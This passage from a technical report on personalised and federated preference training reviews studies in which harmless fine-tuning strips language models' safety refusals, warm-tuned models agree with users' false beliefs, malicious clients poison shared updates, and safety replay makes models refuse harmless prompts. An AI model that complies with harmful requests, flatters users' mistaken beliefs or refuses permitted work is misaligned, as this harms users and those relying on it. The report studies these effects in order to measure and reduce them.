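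The results fit this account. With the largest training sets, Personalized RM reached 86% on P-SOUPS, 88% on Personal-LLM and 68% on TL;DR, while individual models reached 80%, 86% and 62%, so learning from other users added up to 6 points. This gain depended on having enough data. With 1,000 training samples on P-SOUPS, Personalized RM reached only 55%, compared with 74% for individual models. When users want opposite things, other people's labels probably worsen a model's predictions until it has learned which users disagree.

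The gain also varied between users. For the minority user in Personal-LLM, the pooled model was right 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The user's individual model reached 71%, and Personalized RM only 57%. Yet across all eight users, Personalized RM averaged 84% and the individual models 81%. GPO did best for the minority user, at 81%, but fell below 50% for two of the others.

Dong and colleagues also tested users who arrive after training, with 30, 100 or 300 pairs each. GPO reached 83% with 30 pairs and 85% with 100, the same as individual models trained on the full data. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's pairs gave 71–73%, slightly below the 74% it scored without fine-tuning, so a small amount of training didn't help even the client who supplied the data. GPO's results came from simulated users who never contradict themselves, and 30 comparisons from a real person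 would contain less information.

### The personalisation tax in reward models

To measure the tax, Dong and colleagues started from a reward model that was already good at safety and reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench. This benchmark contains pairs of responses of which one is known to be better. On its safety pairs, for example, the reward model should usually score a refusal above a harmful answer. These are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly:

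| Reward model | Personal-LLM: safety | Personal-LLM: reasoning | TL;DR: safety | TL;DR: reasoning | P-SOUPS: safety | P-SOUPS: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92 | 84 | 92 | 84 | 92 | 84 |
| Individual models | 88 | 83 | 93 | 84 | 82 | 77 |
| Pooled model | 83 | 75 | 87 | 83 | 70 | 58 |

Dong and colleagues summarise the damage as a fall of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests. In their detailed results, the individual models lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, and their largest loss, 20 points, was on ordinary chat. The larger falls on safety and reasoning were in the pooled and conditional models. On P-SOUPS, the pooled model lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning, although it learned nothing useful about the users.

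Personalising therefore can't be the whole cause, since training one shared model on these pairs did more damage than training a separate model for each user. One possible reason is that no single rule fits the contradictory labels in the pooled data, so training keeps changing the weights without settling. Each separate model had something consistent to learn.

The losses were large on P-SOUPS, smaller on Personal-LLM and almost absent on TL;DR, the only dataset with human labels. The individual models' accuracy on the TL;DR annotators' own pairs was 65% both before and after training, so they had learned hardly anything that could displace other skills. The TL;DR result therefore doesn't show that training on human preferences is harmless. A dataset in which real people disagree strongly and consistently would be a better test.

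These figures also cover only the reward model's scores, as Dong and colleagues didn't train a language model against them. A reward model that ranks 82% of safety pairs correctly instead of 92% makes more than twice as many mistakes, and a language model trained to maximise its scores could learn the wrong behaviour from those mistakes. How much it would learn depends on which responses it tries during training and on any penalty for moving away from the reference model.

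### Safety losses in models that write answers

Evidence about written answers comes mainly from work on fine-tuning in general. In an early study, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Although the data contained nothing harmful, both models then gave more harmful responses on average, according to Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

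To check whether this was due to luck, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on each dataset five times, with different random seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each version fulfilled. Fine-tuning increased the number every time, but by varying amounts. One model fine-tuned on one dataset fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. A difference of a few percentage points between two defences, each tested on one training run, may therefore be due to chance.

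They then kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own. Training on these did far less harm, so the harm comes mainly from the unfamiliar content or format of the human-written answers, which requires larger changes to the weights. A client whose preferred responses closely resemble what the model already writes is probably at less risk than one that wants an unusual style.

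By 2026 it was clear that very little data can cause this damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. It measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, and their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%.

| Model and training | Unsafe answers (%): before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU (%): before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
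|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

With full training, Llama lost nearly 14 points on MMLU after 100 examples and scored close to chance after 5,000, though Guo and colleagues describe the early loss of general ability as mild. The LoRA results matter more for personalisation, because a provider with many clients will usually train adapters. LoRA did almost no harm with few examples, but after 5,000 it still left Llama giving unsafe answers to 45% of harmful requests. Learning rates and batch sizes also differed between LoRA and full training, so the differences in results may not be due to LoRA alone.

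Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent fine-tuning from making the model unsafe. Guo and colleagues trained one version of Llama on 256 safety examples and another on about 10,000, and neither gave unsafe answers at first. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, 86% of the first version's answers and 60% of the second's were unsafe.

### Why refusals are so easily lost

Direct conflict between the harmless examples and safety, which would show up in the $g^\top\delta$ term, makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two published ranking methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Models trained on these examples still gave unsafe answers to 53–71% of harmful requests, compared with 63–83% after training on random examples.

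They point to curvature instead. After 100 examples, the curvature they measured in one block of the final layer had risen by a factor of about 11 for refusals and 1.2 for a set of science questions. Earlier layers mostly became flatter. On their account, the model still detects a harmful request, but the last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal.

One of their causal tests is weak evidence for this. They copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 97% of the safe model's tendency to begin with a refusal. But the final state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it should restore nearly all of that tendency wherever the damage is.

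Recovery is better evidence that a fine-tuned model retains its knowledge of which requests are dangerous. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the reply with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 60% to 2% in the version with the most safety training, with no change to the weights. An apology contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the model must have retained it. *DataShield* (2026) similarly concludes that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's ability to recognise harm intact and makes it more likely to comply with any request.

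*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several other possible explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, that it depends on a small fraction of the parameters, and that a model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour because pretraining involved so much more data. These explanations are largely compatible, and all imply that refusing is a shallow addition to behaviour the model learned earlier.

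Nearly all these experiments trained models to imitate written answers. The same mechanisms should operate when a client uses DPO, but the figures may differ.

### When the client's preference is itself the trouble

Many clients might reasonably want a warm model. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models on them. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. The warm models also agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

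The usual checks would have missed this, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and their scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, held steady except for one small model on MMLU. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the larger models on the same conversations in a cold style. Those models' error rates stayed about the same or fell, so they concluded that warmth had caused the extra errors.

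Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They added a control that Ibrahim and colleagues had not used, training on conversations from the same public source with the original replies unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, this neutral training lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a maths test, from 39% to 25% and a truthfulness score from 74% to 65%. Training on warm replies lowered truthfulness by the same amount but did not lower maths accuracy. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the declines to the mismatch between conversational training data and factual tests.

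They also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples from the same kinds of task as the tests. Training on this dataset did little harm to Llama's maths, truthfulness or factual recall, even when the replies were uniformly warm. But on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true, the uniformly warm versions of all three models scored 23, 9 and 13 points lower than the originals. Versions whose tone varied with the task, warm for emotional support and direct for maths, did better than the uniformly warm ones for all three models. The test has only 125 items, so the smaller drops are uncertain.

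The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Unfamiliar data can damage a small model whatever its tone, and a preference for warmth in every situation can reduce honesty on top of that. The cold control used models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, which may simply tolerate fine-tuning better than the 8-billion-parameter models on which the neutral control did most damage. For a client that wants warmth, the sensible target seems to be warmth where it suits the question. (Profiles and memories in the prompt can also make answers more sycophantic or less safe without any change to the weights, as *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) and *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found.)

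### Adding general and safety data

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to put the missing behaviour back into the client's training. If a share $\rho$ of the training signal comes from general or safety examples, the client minimises

$$(1-\rho)\,L_i(\theta_i) + \rho\,L_{\text{gen}}(\theta_i)$$

A change that damages the general behaviour now raises the loss that the client is trying to reduce.

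Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, measured what this costs. They gave LLaMA2-7B safety training, then used LoRA to adapt it to school maths, to sentiment classification or to writing code. Ordinary training left it giving unsafe answers to 66% of harmful requests after maths, 46% after code and only 6% after sentiment. The defences in the table below kept a small store of safety examples, equal to 5% of the client's data:

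| Training | Unsafe answers (%) after maths | After sentiment | After code | Maths score (%) | Sentiment score (%) | Code score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 94.4 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 87.3 | 20.1 |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 22.6 | 95.4 | 20.7 |

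Dark Experience Replay stores the raw output scores that the safe model gave for each safety example, and penalises the new model for departing from them. This preserves more than the refusal itself, because the scores also record how strongly the safe model favoured each alternative word. Refresh Learning replays safety examples with an extra step that unlearns unimportant details, and it lost 8 points on sentiment. The other losses are small. The maths test has 500 problems, which gives each score a standard error of nearly 2 points, so a drop from 24.8% to 22.0% could be chance.

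A less visible problem is that the model may start refusing harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues measured this in a harder test, in which 10% of the client's maths data was harmful. Training with Dark Experience Replay kept unsafe answers down to 2.3%, but the model refused 14.4% of safe prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training. Such refusals would hinder hospital clinicians, who have good reasons to ask about lethal doses.

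Safety data can also come after training for the client. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with only ten examples, and general test scores mostly held up, although one version of Llama lost nearly 11 points on a reading test. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that in models trained for long chains of reasoning, a later round of safety training restored safety but reduced reasoning ability. Ten examples are a lighter treatment than a full round of safety training, and short multiple-choice tests may not detect damage to long arguments.

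Safety examples help preserve safe behaviour, but arithmetic and factual recall need examples of their own. To protect the model's abilities more broadly, a provider can mix some of the original pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that this can even lower the loss on new data from the fine-tuning domain, because it limits overfitting. Domains far from the pretraining data caused the most forgetting and benefited most from the added text. If a client has a few hundred pairs on an unusual subject, adding unrelated pretraining text may therefore improve the model's responses to that client's prompts.

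### Restricting the update

Gradient projection, which Alssum and colleagues tested under the name A-GEM, uses the stored safety examples differently. At each step it computes the client's gradient $g_{\text{user}}$ and the gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ of the loss on the safety examples. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the client would raise the safety loss, so the method removes the conflicting part:

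$$g_{\text{user}} \leftarrow g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}^\top g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

For instance, with $g_{\text{user}} = (1,-2)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0,1)$, the dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is $(1,0)$. The client's update still changes the first coordinate but no longer changes the second.

The method recomputes both gradients at every step, so it addresses more than direct conflict, which Guo and colleagues found to be a minor part of the problem. Once the model has moved slightly away from its safe starting point, the safety gradient is no longer near zero, and the projection blocks updates that would further increase the safety loss. On harmless data, the method kept unsafe answers below 2% with almost no loss of performance on the client's task. When a tenth of the data was harmful, unsafe answers rose to 7–17%, because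 the client's data and the safety data then pushed the model in opposite directions.

Cruder restrictions protect less. LoRA limits every update to a low rank without regard to safety, and it can protect very little, as in Alssum and colleagues' 66% result. SafeLoRA projects the adapter towards directions associated with earlier safety training, but in the test with 10% harmful data, 24–72% of answers were still unsafe, depending on the task. With a penalty on changing the weights most important for safety, 45% of answers were unsafe after harmless maths training. Guo and colleagues tried training that favours flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. This roughly halved the unsafe answers for the ordinary version of Qwen after 100 examples but only lowered them from 75% to 63% for Llama.

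A provider could also leave out the client's riskiest examples, which *DataShield* proposes to identify before training. In Guo and colleagues' test, training on even the examples with the least gradient conflict eliminated most refusals, so removing examples by that measure alone is unlikely to be enough.

### When the data stay with the clients

Federated training makes these remedies harder to supervise, but not much harder to run. The safety examples belong to the developer, so the server can send every client the same small set along with the model. The clients then mix those examples with their private pairs or use them for gradient projection. In Alssum and colleagues' test with harmful maths data, Dark Experience Replay kept unsafe answers at 3.5% with only 50 safety examples and at 2.3% with 250, and a phone could easily store that many.

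However, the server can't inspect the clients' pairs. Ordinary private data can contain toxic material, such as angry emails, which can weaken a small model's refusals during federated preference training. *FedDetox* (2026) cleans this data on the device before training. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) addresses the separate threat of malicious clients. It found serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious, and it tries to filter out their updates before averaging.

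Averaging the clients' updates also offers some protection. If two equally weighted clients move a weight that safety depends on by +0.1 and −0.1, the average change is zero and the shared model is unharmed, but each client's own version suffers the full damage. More generally, if the general loss curves upwards in every direction, the curvature term for the averaged update can't exceed the average of the clients' own curvature terms. Averaging doesn't help when all the clients push the model in the same direction. The greater willingness to comply that *DataShield* found after harmless fine-tuning may be a change that clients share in this way.

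A provider that tests only the shared model can miss damage in the personalised ones. If a client's private adapter never leaves the client's device, the safety and reasoning tests also have to run on that device, after the client's last round of training.

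## Penalties that hold a client's model near a reference

A distance penalty needs only a reference model that already behaves well, whereas replay and gradient projection need examples of the behaviour they protect. The client minimises the loss on its own pairs plus a penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalty also limits overfitting by discouraging large changes, for which a client with few pairs has only weak evidence. The behaviour it protects depends on how it measures distance.

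### Distance between parameters

The simplest measure is the squared distance between two sets of parameters. If $\bar\theta$ is the shared model, client $i$ minimises

$$L_i(\theta_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta_i - \bar\theta\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Three well-known federated methods use this expression in different ways. In FedProx, the clients take some training steps on it in each round and the server averages the results, so everyone ends up with one shared model. The penalty only stops the clients from drifting far apart between averages. (Chen and colleagues analysed a version in which clients keep their own parameters.)

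In pFedMe, each client keeps its $\theta_i$ as a personalised model. The method sets $\bar\theta$ to minimise the sum of the clients' penalised losses, which places it at the average of the personalised models. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) trains $\bar\theta$ separately, usually with FedAvg. In each round, a participating client trains its copy of the shared model and sends back the update. It then takes a few steps on its private model, using the gradient $\nabla L_i(\theta_i) + \lambda(\theta_i - \bar\theta)$. The private model never leaves the client and never affects the shared one.

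If $\lambda$ is zero, FedProx becomes FedAvg, while Ditto gives every client a separately trained model. As $\lambda$ grows, Ditto's private models approach the shared model.

A quadratic loss shows what happens in between. Suppose that $L_i(\theta_i) = \frac{1}{2}(\theta_i - m_i)^2$, where $m_i$ is the value that fits the client's own data best. Setting the derivative $(\theta_i - m_i) + \lambda(\theta_i - \bar\theta)$ to zero gives

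$$\theta_i = \frac{m_i + \lambda\,\bar\theta}{1+\lambda}$$

The client's own estimate therefore gets a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$. This equals the best local weight from the earlier example, $T/(T+S/n)$, when

$$\lambda^* = \frac{S/n}{T}$$

The best $\lambda$ is the noise in the client's estimate divided by the real variation between clients. With $S = 1$ and $T = 0.04$, it is 2.5 for a client with 10 comparisons, 1 for one with 25 and 0.0625 for one with 400. Li and colleagues derive the same ratio for estimating a single number, and find that it minimises both the average error and the spread of errors across clients. If some clients send corrupted updates, the best $\lambda$ is smaller because the shared model is less reliable.

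When $L_i$ is the average loss over a client's comparisons, the best $\lambda$ depends on $n$, so no single value suits every client. If $L_i$ is instead the sum of those losses, the fixed strength $S/T$ from the earlier example suits every client.

Li and colleagues tested Ditto mostly on images. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, the shared model reached 80.4% accuracy, separate models 62.8% and Ditto 83.4%. In a second comparison, plain fine-tuning of the shared model reached 81.5% and Ditto 83.6%, so fine-tuning achieved only about a third of Ditto's gain over the shared model. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, fine-tuning reached 91.2% and Ditto 91.4%.

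The penalty's benefit also depends on the quality of the reference. When a fifth of the devices sent malicious updates designed to dominate the average, the shared FEMNIST model's accuracy fell to 31.4%. Ditto still reached 61.3%, slightly below the 62.0% that clients got by training alone.

A more general weakness of squared distance is that it treats all directions alike, even though two steps of the same length can do very different amounts of damage, as the earlier curvature example showed. Elastic weight consolidation tries to correct this by weighting each parameter by its Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the model's outputs depend on it. In Li and colleagues' comparison it reached 81.0% on FEMNIST, no better than plain fine-tuning. But they measured accuracy only on each client's own images, so the result doesn't show whether the weighting protects other abilities. The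 evidence on safety isn't encouraging either, since a penalty of this kind left 45% of answers unsafe in Alssum and colleagues' maths test.

### An early test on a language model

In *Profit*, Collins, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied the trade-off on the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM, Google's language model. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a soft prompt, a sequence of 10 vectors (40,960 trainable numbers) placed before the user's text. They first trained one shared prompt with FedAvg, and each new client then adapted it to its own examples.

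Collins and colleagues divided a collection of 1,761 language tasks among 3,520 training clients, each with about 1,200 examples. At the highest level of heterogeneity, a typical client had a single task. At the middle level it had about 118 tasks of one type, and at the lowest about 640 tasks of 50 types. The test clients were the same at all three levels and had types of task that no training client had.

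After adaptation, Collins and colleagues scored each client's prompt twice, from 0 to 1, by how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones. The local score used new examples from the same client, and the global score used examples from all the test clients. The global score, which they call robustness, measures what this report calls cross-client generalisation. It provides little evidence about safety or about skills that no test client's tasks required.

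The learning rate alone made a large difference to the global score. With a rate of about 0.3, clients reached an average local score of 0.32 within 10 passes through their data, but the global score fell to 0.15. With a rate of 0.01, they needed 64 passes to reach the same local score, but the global score never fell below 0.19. Even without an explicit penalty, two prompts can therefore fit a client equally well but differ in how much they reduce performance elsewhere.

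Phones may not be able to afford 64 passes, so Collins and colleagues looked for ways to get a similar result in 10. One was the squared-distance penalty, applied to the prompt. The other was model averaging, in which the client trains without a penalty and then mixes the result with the shared prompt:

$$P_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,P_i + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{shared}}$$

Each method improved the trade-off for shared prompts from all three levels of heterogeneity, as did the two combined. Training only some of the prompt's vectors didn't help. Collins and colleagues plot these results without giving numbers, so the gains are hard to compare with those from a lower learning rate.

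For the quadratic loss above, model averaging with $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$ gives exactly Ditto's solution. For example, a penalty weight of $\lambda = 2.5$ corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.29. For a real network the two solutions generally differ, but averaging lets a client train once and then try many values of $\alpha$, whereas each new $\lambda$ requires training again.

Shared prompts trained with FedAvg, in which clients take several steps before sending an update, kept higher global scores than prompts trained by sending a gradient after every batch. The difference was larger when the training clients' data were more similar.

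Averages hid large differences between clients. Global scores dropped sharply during adaptation for the tenth of clients with the lowest scores, but hardly changed for the top tenth. A single penalty setting is therefore probably too weak for some clients and unnecessarily strong for others.

A penalty also has to limit overfitting. When clients had only 64 examples, even the local score eventually fell with more training, and its best value was 0.01–0.02 lower than with 256.

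Collins and colleagues also tried an idealised method that uses the correct answer to choose, for each question, whichever of the personalised and shared prompts did better. It did far better than any single prompt on both scores. Taking the better of two attempts makes any method look better, and a real system wouldn't have the correct answer. Still, the result suggests that part of the trade-off comes from using one compromise prompt for every question.

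### Noisy gradients from sparse data

A squared-distance penalty charges as much for a move that the client's data strongly support as for one that results from a few unusual examples. Kim and Lee, whose PAC-Bayes reasoning treats the shared model as a starting belief, try to separate the two. Their method, pFLAlign, scales each parameter's gradient $g$ by an estimate of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g]^2}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}$$

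which is close to 1 when successive batches agree and close to 0 when they mostly cancel out. If the gradient averages 1 with a variance of 0.25, the factor is 0.8. If the variance is 9, the factor is 0.1.

The second part of the method works across rounds. A client starts each round from the shared model plus its own offset, the distance it moved from the shared model last time. During training it removes part of this offset, parameter by parameter, in proportion to the probability that the current gradients point the other way. If the gradients carry no information about a parameter, the client removes half of its offset over the round. If they consistently point against the offset, it removes nearly all of it. In effect, each parameter has its own penalty strength, which depends on the data.

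Kim and Lee tested this with instruction tuning, in which a model imitates written answers, so their experiments used no preference pairs. They used four clients, each with one task, and two small models, LLaMA-3.2 with 1 billion parameters and OPT with 1.3 billion. On FLAN, where each client had 300 training examples, pFLAlign raised LLaMA's average score for overlap with the correct answers from FedAvg's 37.0 to 44.3. Most of the gain came from the paraphrasing client, whose score rose from 17.6 to 40.6. The score for the client that turned structured data into text fell from 43.5 to 38.0.

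The other results were closer. On Dolly, pFLAlign scored 37.6 with LLaMA, against 37.0 for FedAvg and 39.7 for the best method. With OPT, it had the highest average on both datasets, but its leads were well within the confidence intervals, which reached ±7.6 points on FLAN. FedProx made no clear difference to LLaMA, scoring 37.5 on Dolly and 36.2 on FLAN, while FedAvg scored 37.0 on both. All these scores measure own-client generalisation, so pFLAlign may protect other abilities better or worse than its rivals.

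### Distance between outputs

Two sets of parameters can be far apart and still give the same answers, as with the rescaled LoRA matrices mentioned earlier. The KL penalty avoids this by comparing the probabilities that the models give to answers. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r/\beta)$.

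Suppose the reference gives a long reply to the hospital's question with probability 0.8 and a short one with probability 0.2, and the hospital's reward is 1 higher for the short reply. With $\beta = 1$, the relative weights of the long and short replies are 0.8 and $0.2 \times e \approx 0.54$, so the short reply's probability rises to about 0.40. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are 0.8 and $0.2 \times e^{10} \approx 4{,}400$, so its probability rises above 0.999.

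The change is abrupt because the penalty is bounded here. Abandoning the long reply altogether produces a KL divergence of only $\log 5$, or 1.61. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.16, while the expected reward rises by 0.8. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is 1.61, which exceeds the reward gained from a complete switch.

Only the ratio $r/\beta$ affects the result, so the same $\beta$ can constrain two clients' models to very different degrees. A client who chooses the short reply 90% of the time has a reward margin of 2.20, and one who chooses it 60% of the time has a margin of 0.41. At $\beta = 1$, the short reply's probability rises to 0.69 for the first client and to 0.27 for the second. This difference is reasonable if the margins reflect real preferences. But a reward model that has overfitted a few dozen pairs may produce large margins too, in which case the penalty is weakest for the client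 with the least evidence.

The KL penalty also covers only the prompts sampled in training. If the hospital's prompts contain no arithmetic, its model could change all its answers to arithmetic questions without increasing the measured KL divergence. Parameter distance, though a crude measure, reflects every change to the model. The KL penalty can cover this gap if it is also computed on general prompts, which need no preference labels. Dark Experience Replay does something similar with safety prompts.

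### When every pair agrees

DPO has a further problem, because its strength setting may not limit the model at all. For one pair, let

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. If the client would choose $y_w$ with a probability of $p$ each time, the expected loss is lowest at

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

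With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 22 for $p = 0.9$ and 46 for $p = 0.99$. For $p = 1$ there is no minimum, because the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows. A larger $\beta$ changes how quickly the loss falls but doesn't create a minimum. The ideal solution gives $y_l$ a probability of zero, whatever probability the reference gave it. Azar and colleagues made this argument about preference training in general.

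This problem is especially serious for a client with few preference pairs. Each pair usually has only one label, so the observed choice is 100% consistent even if the clinicians would reverse one judgement in ten on another day. With many similar pairs, those reversals would appear as contradictions and keep $h$ finite. With a few hundred pairs on different subjects, a large model can fit each one separately. How far the model moves from the reference then depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

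*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that training on perfectly consistent preferences can push a model to extremes absent from its training data. Li, Zhou and colleagues relabelled human comparisons of Reddit summaries so that three of ten workers always preferred the shorter summary and the other seven always preferred the longer one. They then trained a 6-billion-parameter model with a personalised form of DPO and $\beta = 0.5$. On 50 new posts, the model generated empty summaries for the three workers, although the training data contained none.

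Li and colleagues count the empty summary as a success, since it is the best possible answer for someone who always wants fewer words. The model also ranked 94% of new pairs correctly for these workers, so it had not overfitted. But an empty summary would be useless to a real hospital that likes short answers. Accuracy on pairs can't reveal this problem if both replies in every pair are sensible.

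Two simple methods restore a finite target. The first is to assume that each label is wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$, which has the same effect as replacing $p = 1$ with $p = 1-\varepsilon$. The second is IPO, a loss proposed by Azar and colleagues that trains $h$ towards the fixed value $1/(2\beta)$, or 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. Both also limit how much the model changes for a client whose preference really is absolute, but that usually does less harm than empty answers.

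Even a finite $h$ doesn't determine the probability of the preferred reply. If the log-probability of the preferred reply falls by 5 and that of the rejected reply falls by 15, $h$ rises from 0 to 10 and the DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ drops from 0.69 to 0.31. The model is now much less likely to give either reply, and the lost probability has moved to replies that nobody compared.

### Anchoring the reference's own answers

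Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *BAPO*, found that DPO does reduce the probability of other good answers. They asked the reference model to answer each client's prompts, then tracked the probability of those answers during personalised training. It fell along with the probability of the rejected replies. Their method, base-anchored preference optimisation (BAPO), adds a penalty for this fall:

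$$L_{\text{BAPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b|x)}\right)$$

Here $y_b$ is the reference model's own answer to the prompt. The penalty is zero if the trained model gives $y_b$ at least as much probability as the reference does. With $\lambda = 5$, the value used in the main experiments, a 10% fall in this probability adds about 0.53 to the loss, nearly as much as a pair's whole DPO loss at the start of training. A client can generate the reference answers once and store them, so the penalty adds only modest computation.

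If $y_b$ is a random sample from the reference, the average of the logarithm is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. This is the usual divergence with the two models swapped, and it penalises the trained model much more for abandoning replies that the reference would often give. In the example of the long and short replies, the model trained with $\beta = 0.1$ has a usual divergence of about 1.6 from the reference and a swapped divergence of about 6.4.

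Lee and colleagues tested BAPO on Phi-3-mini, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter model. They trained a separate adapter for each of the six styles in P-SOUPS, such as concise or friendly, and for each of four domains in a second dataset, such as business or literature. The table gives percentages of correct answers, averaged over the six styles or the four domains. The last column is accuracy on held-out pairs with the client's preference.

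| Model | Science questions | MMLU humanities | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty | Client's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 79.8 | 55.4 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 80.3 | – |
| DPO, styles | 78.5 | 53.7 | 81.4 | 87.9 | 76.0 | 93.2 |
| BAPO, styles | 81.0 | 55.1 | 84.0 | 87.9 | 80.6 | 97.8 |
| DPO, domains | 78.5 | 54.1 | 82.6 | 91.8 | 80.7 | 87.1 |
| BAPO, domains | 80.9 | 55.6 | 85.2 | 93.1 | 81.2 | 97.0 |

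BAPO mostly kept the reference's abilities and also ranked the clients' pairs more accurately, so on this model it avoided the trade-off that a penalty usually brings. But the differences in general ability are fairly small, and the helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty tests have about 60 questions each, so one question changes a score by about 1.7 points. For the style preferences, BAPO didn't help preserve harmlessness, while two other variants of preference training kept it at the reference's 89.7%.

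The damage from DPO also depended on what the client wanted. Training for literature reduced accuracy on science questions more than training for academic answers did. Training for a friendly style reduced honesty, while training for academic answers improved it. On the social science part of MMLU, the standard deviation of scores across styles was 8.4 points for DPO and 3.0 for BAPO. Making results more predictable may therefore be as useful as raising the average.

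IPO did very badly in the same comparison, despite its finite target. Its accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 81.9% to 51.2% after training on styles and to 19.8% after training on domains. Unsuitable training settings probably caused the drop, since there is no obvious reason a fixed target for $h$ would cause it, but the result shows that a finite target is not enough to protect general ability.

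Anchoring helped very little on Gemma-2B, a smaller model. With the style preferences, the average score for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty fell from 67.4% to 63.9% under DPO and to 64.2% under BAPO. BAPO never beat DPO by more than 0.3 points in general ability, and the two methods were equally accurate on the clients' pairs. One favourable result, on Phi-3, is weak evidence that anchoring helps models in general.

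Lee and colleagues explain the good results on Phi-3 with a linear model in which general quality and personal taste depend on separate features. If the general part is already known, the client's data only have to determine the smaller personal part. They acknowledge that the two parts can overlap. A user may want jokes that count as harmful under the reference, and holding the model near the reference then works against that preference.

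The hospital has a milder version of this conflict. The reference usually gives long replies, and the hospital wants them to become rare. With only the two replies from the earlier example, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the model wouldn't move at all, because at the start the DPO loss falls by 0.05 per unit of $h$ while the anchor penalty rises by 0.8. A real model has more freedom, because it can keep one stored answer likely while changing many others. But accuracy on pairs only measures how the model ranks replies it is given, so a strongly anchored model could rank the short replies first and still write long ones.

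### Training with and without the client's identity

Li and colleagues' personalised DPO protects something different, namely what clients have in common. It trains one model for everybody and gives it a learned description of the client along with the prompt. Each pair enters the loss twice, once with the client's own description and once with a generic one:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\,\log\sigma(\beta h_{\text{client}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\log\sigma(\beta h_{\text{generic}})\big]$$

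The second term trains the model to respond well when it doesn't know who is asking. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes that term. (The Personalized RM in Dong and colleagues' benchmark applies the same idea to reward models.)

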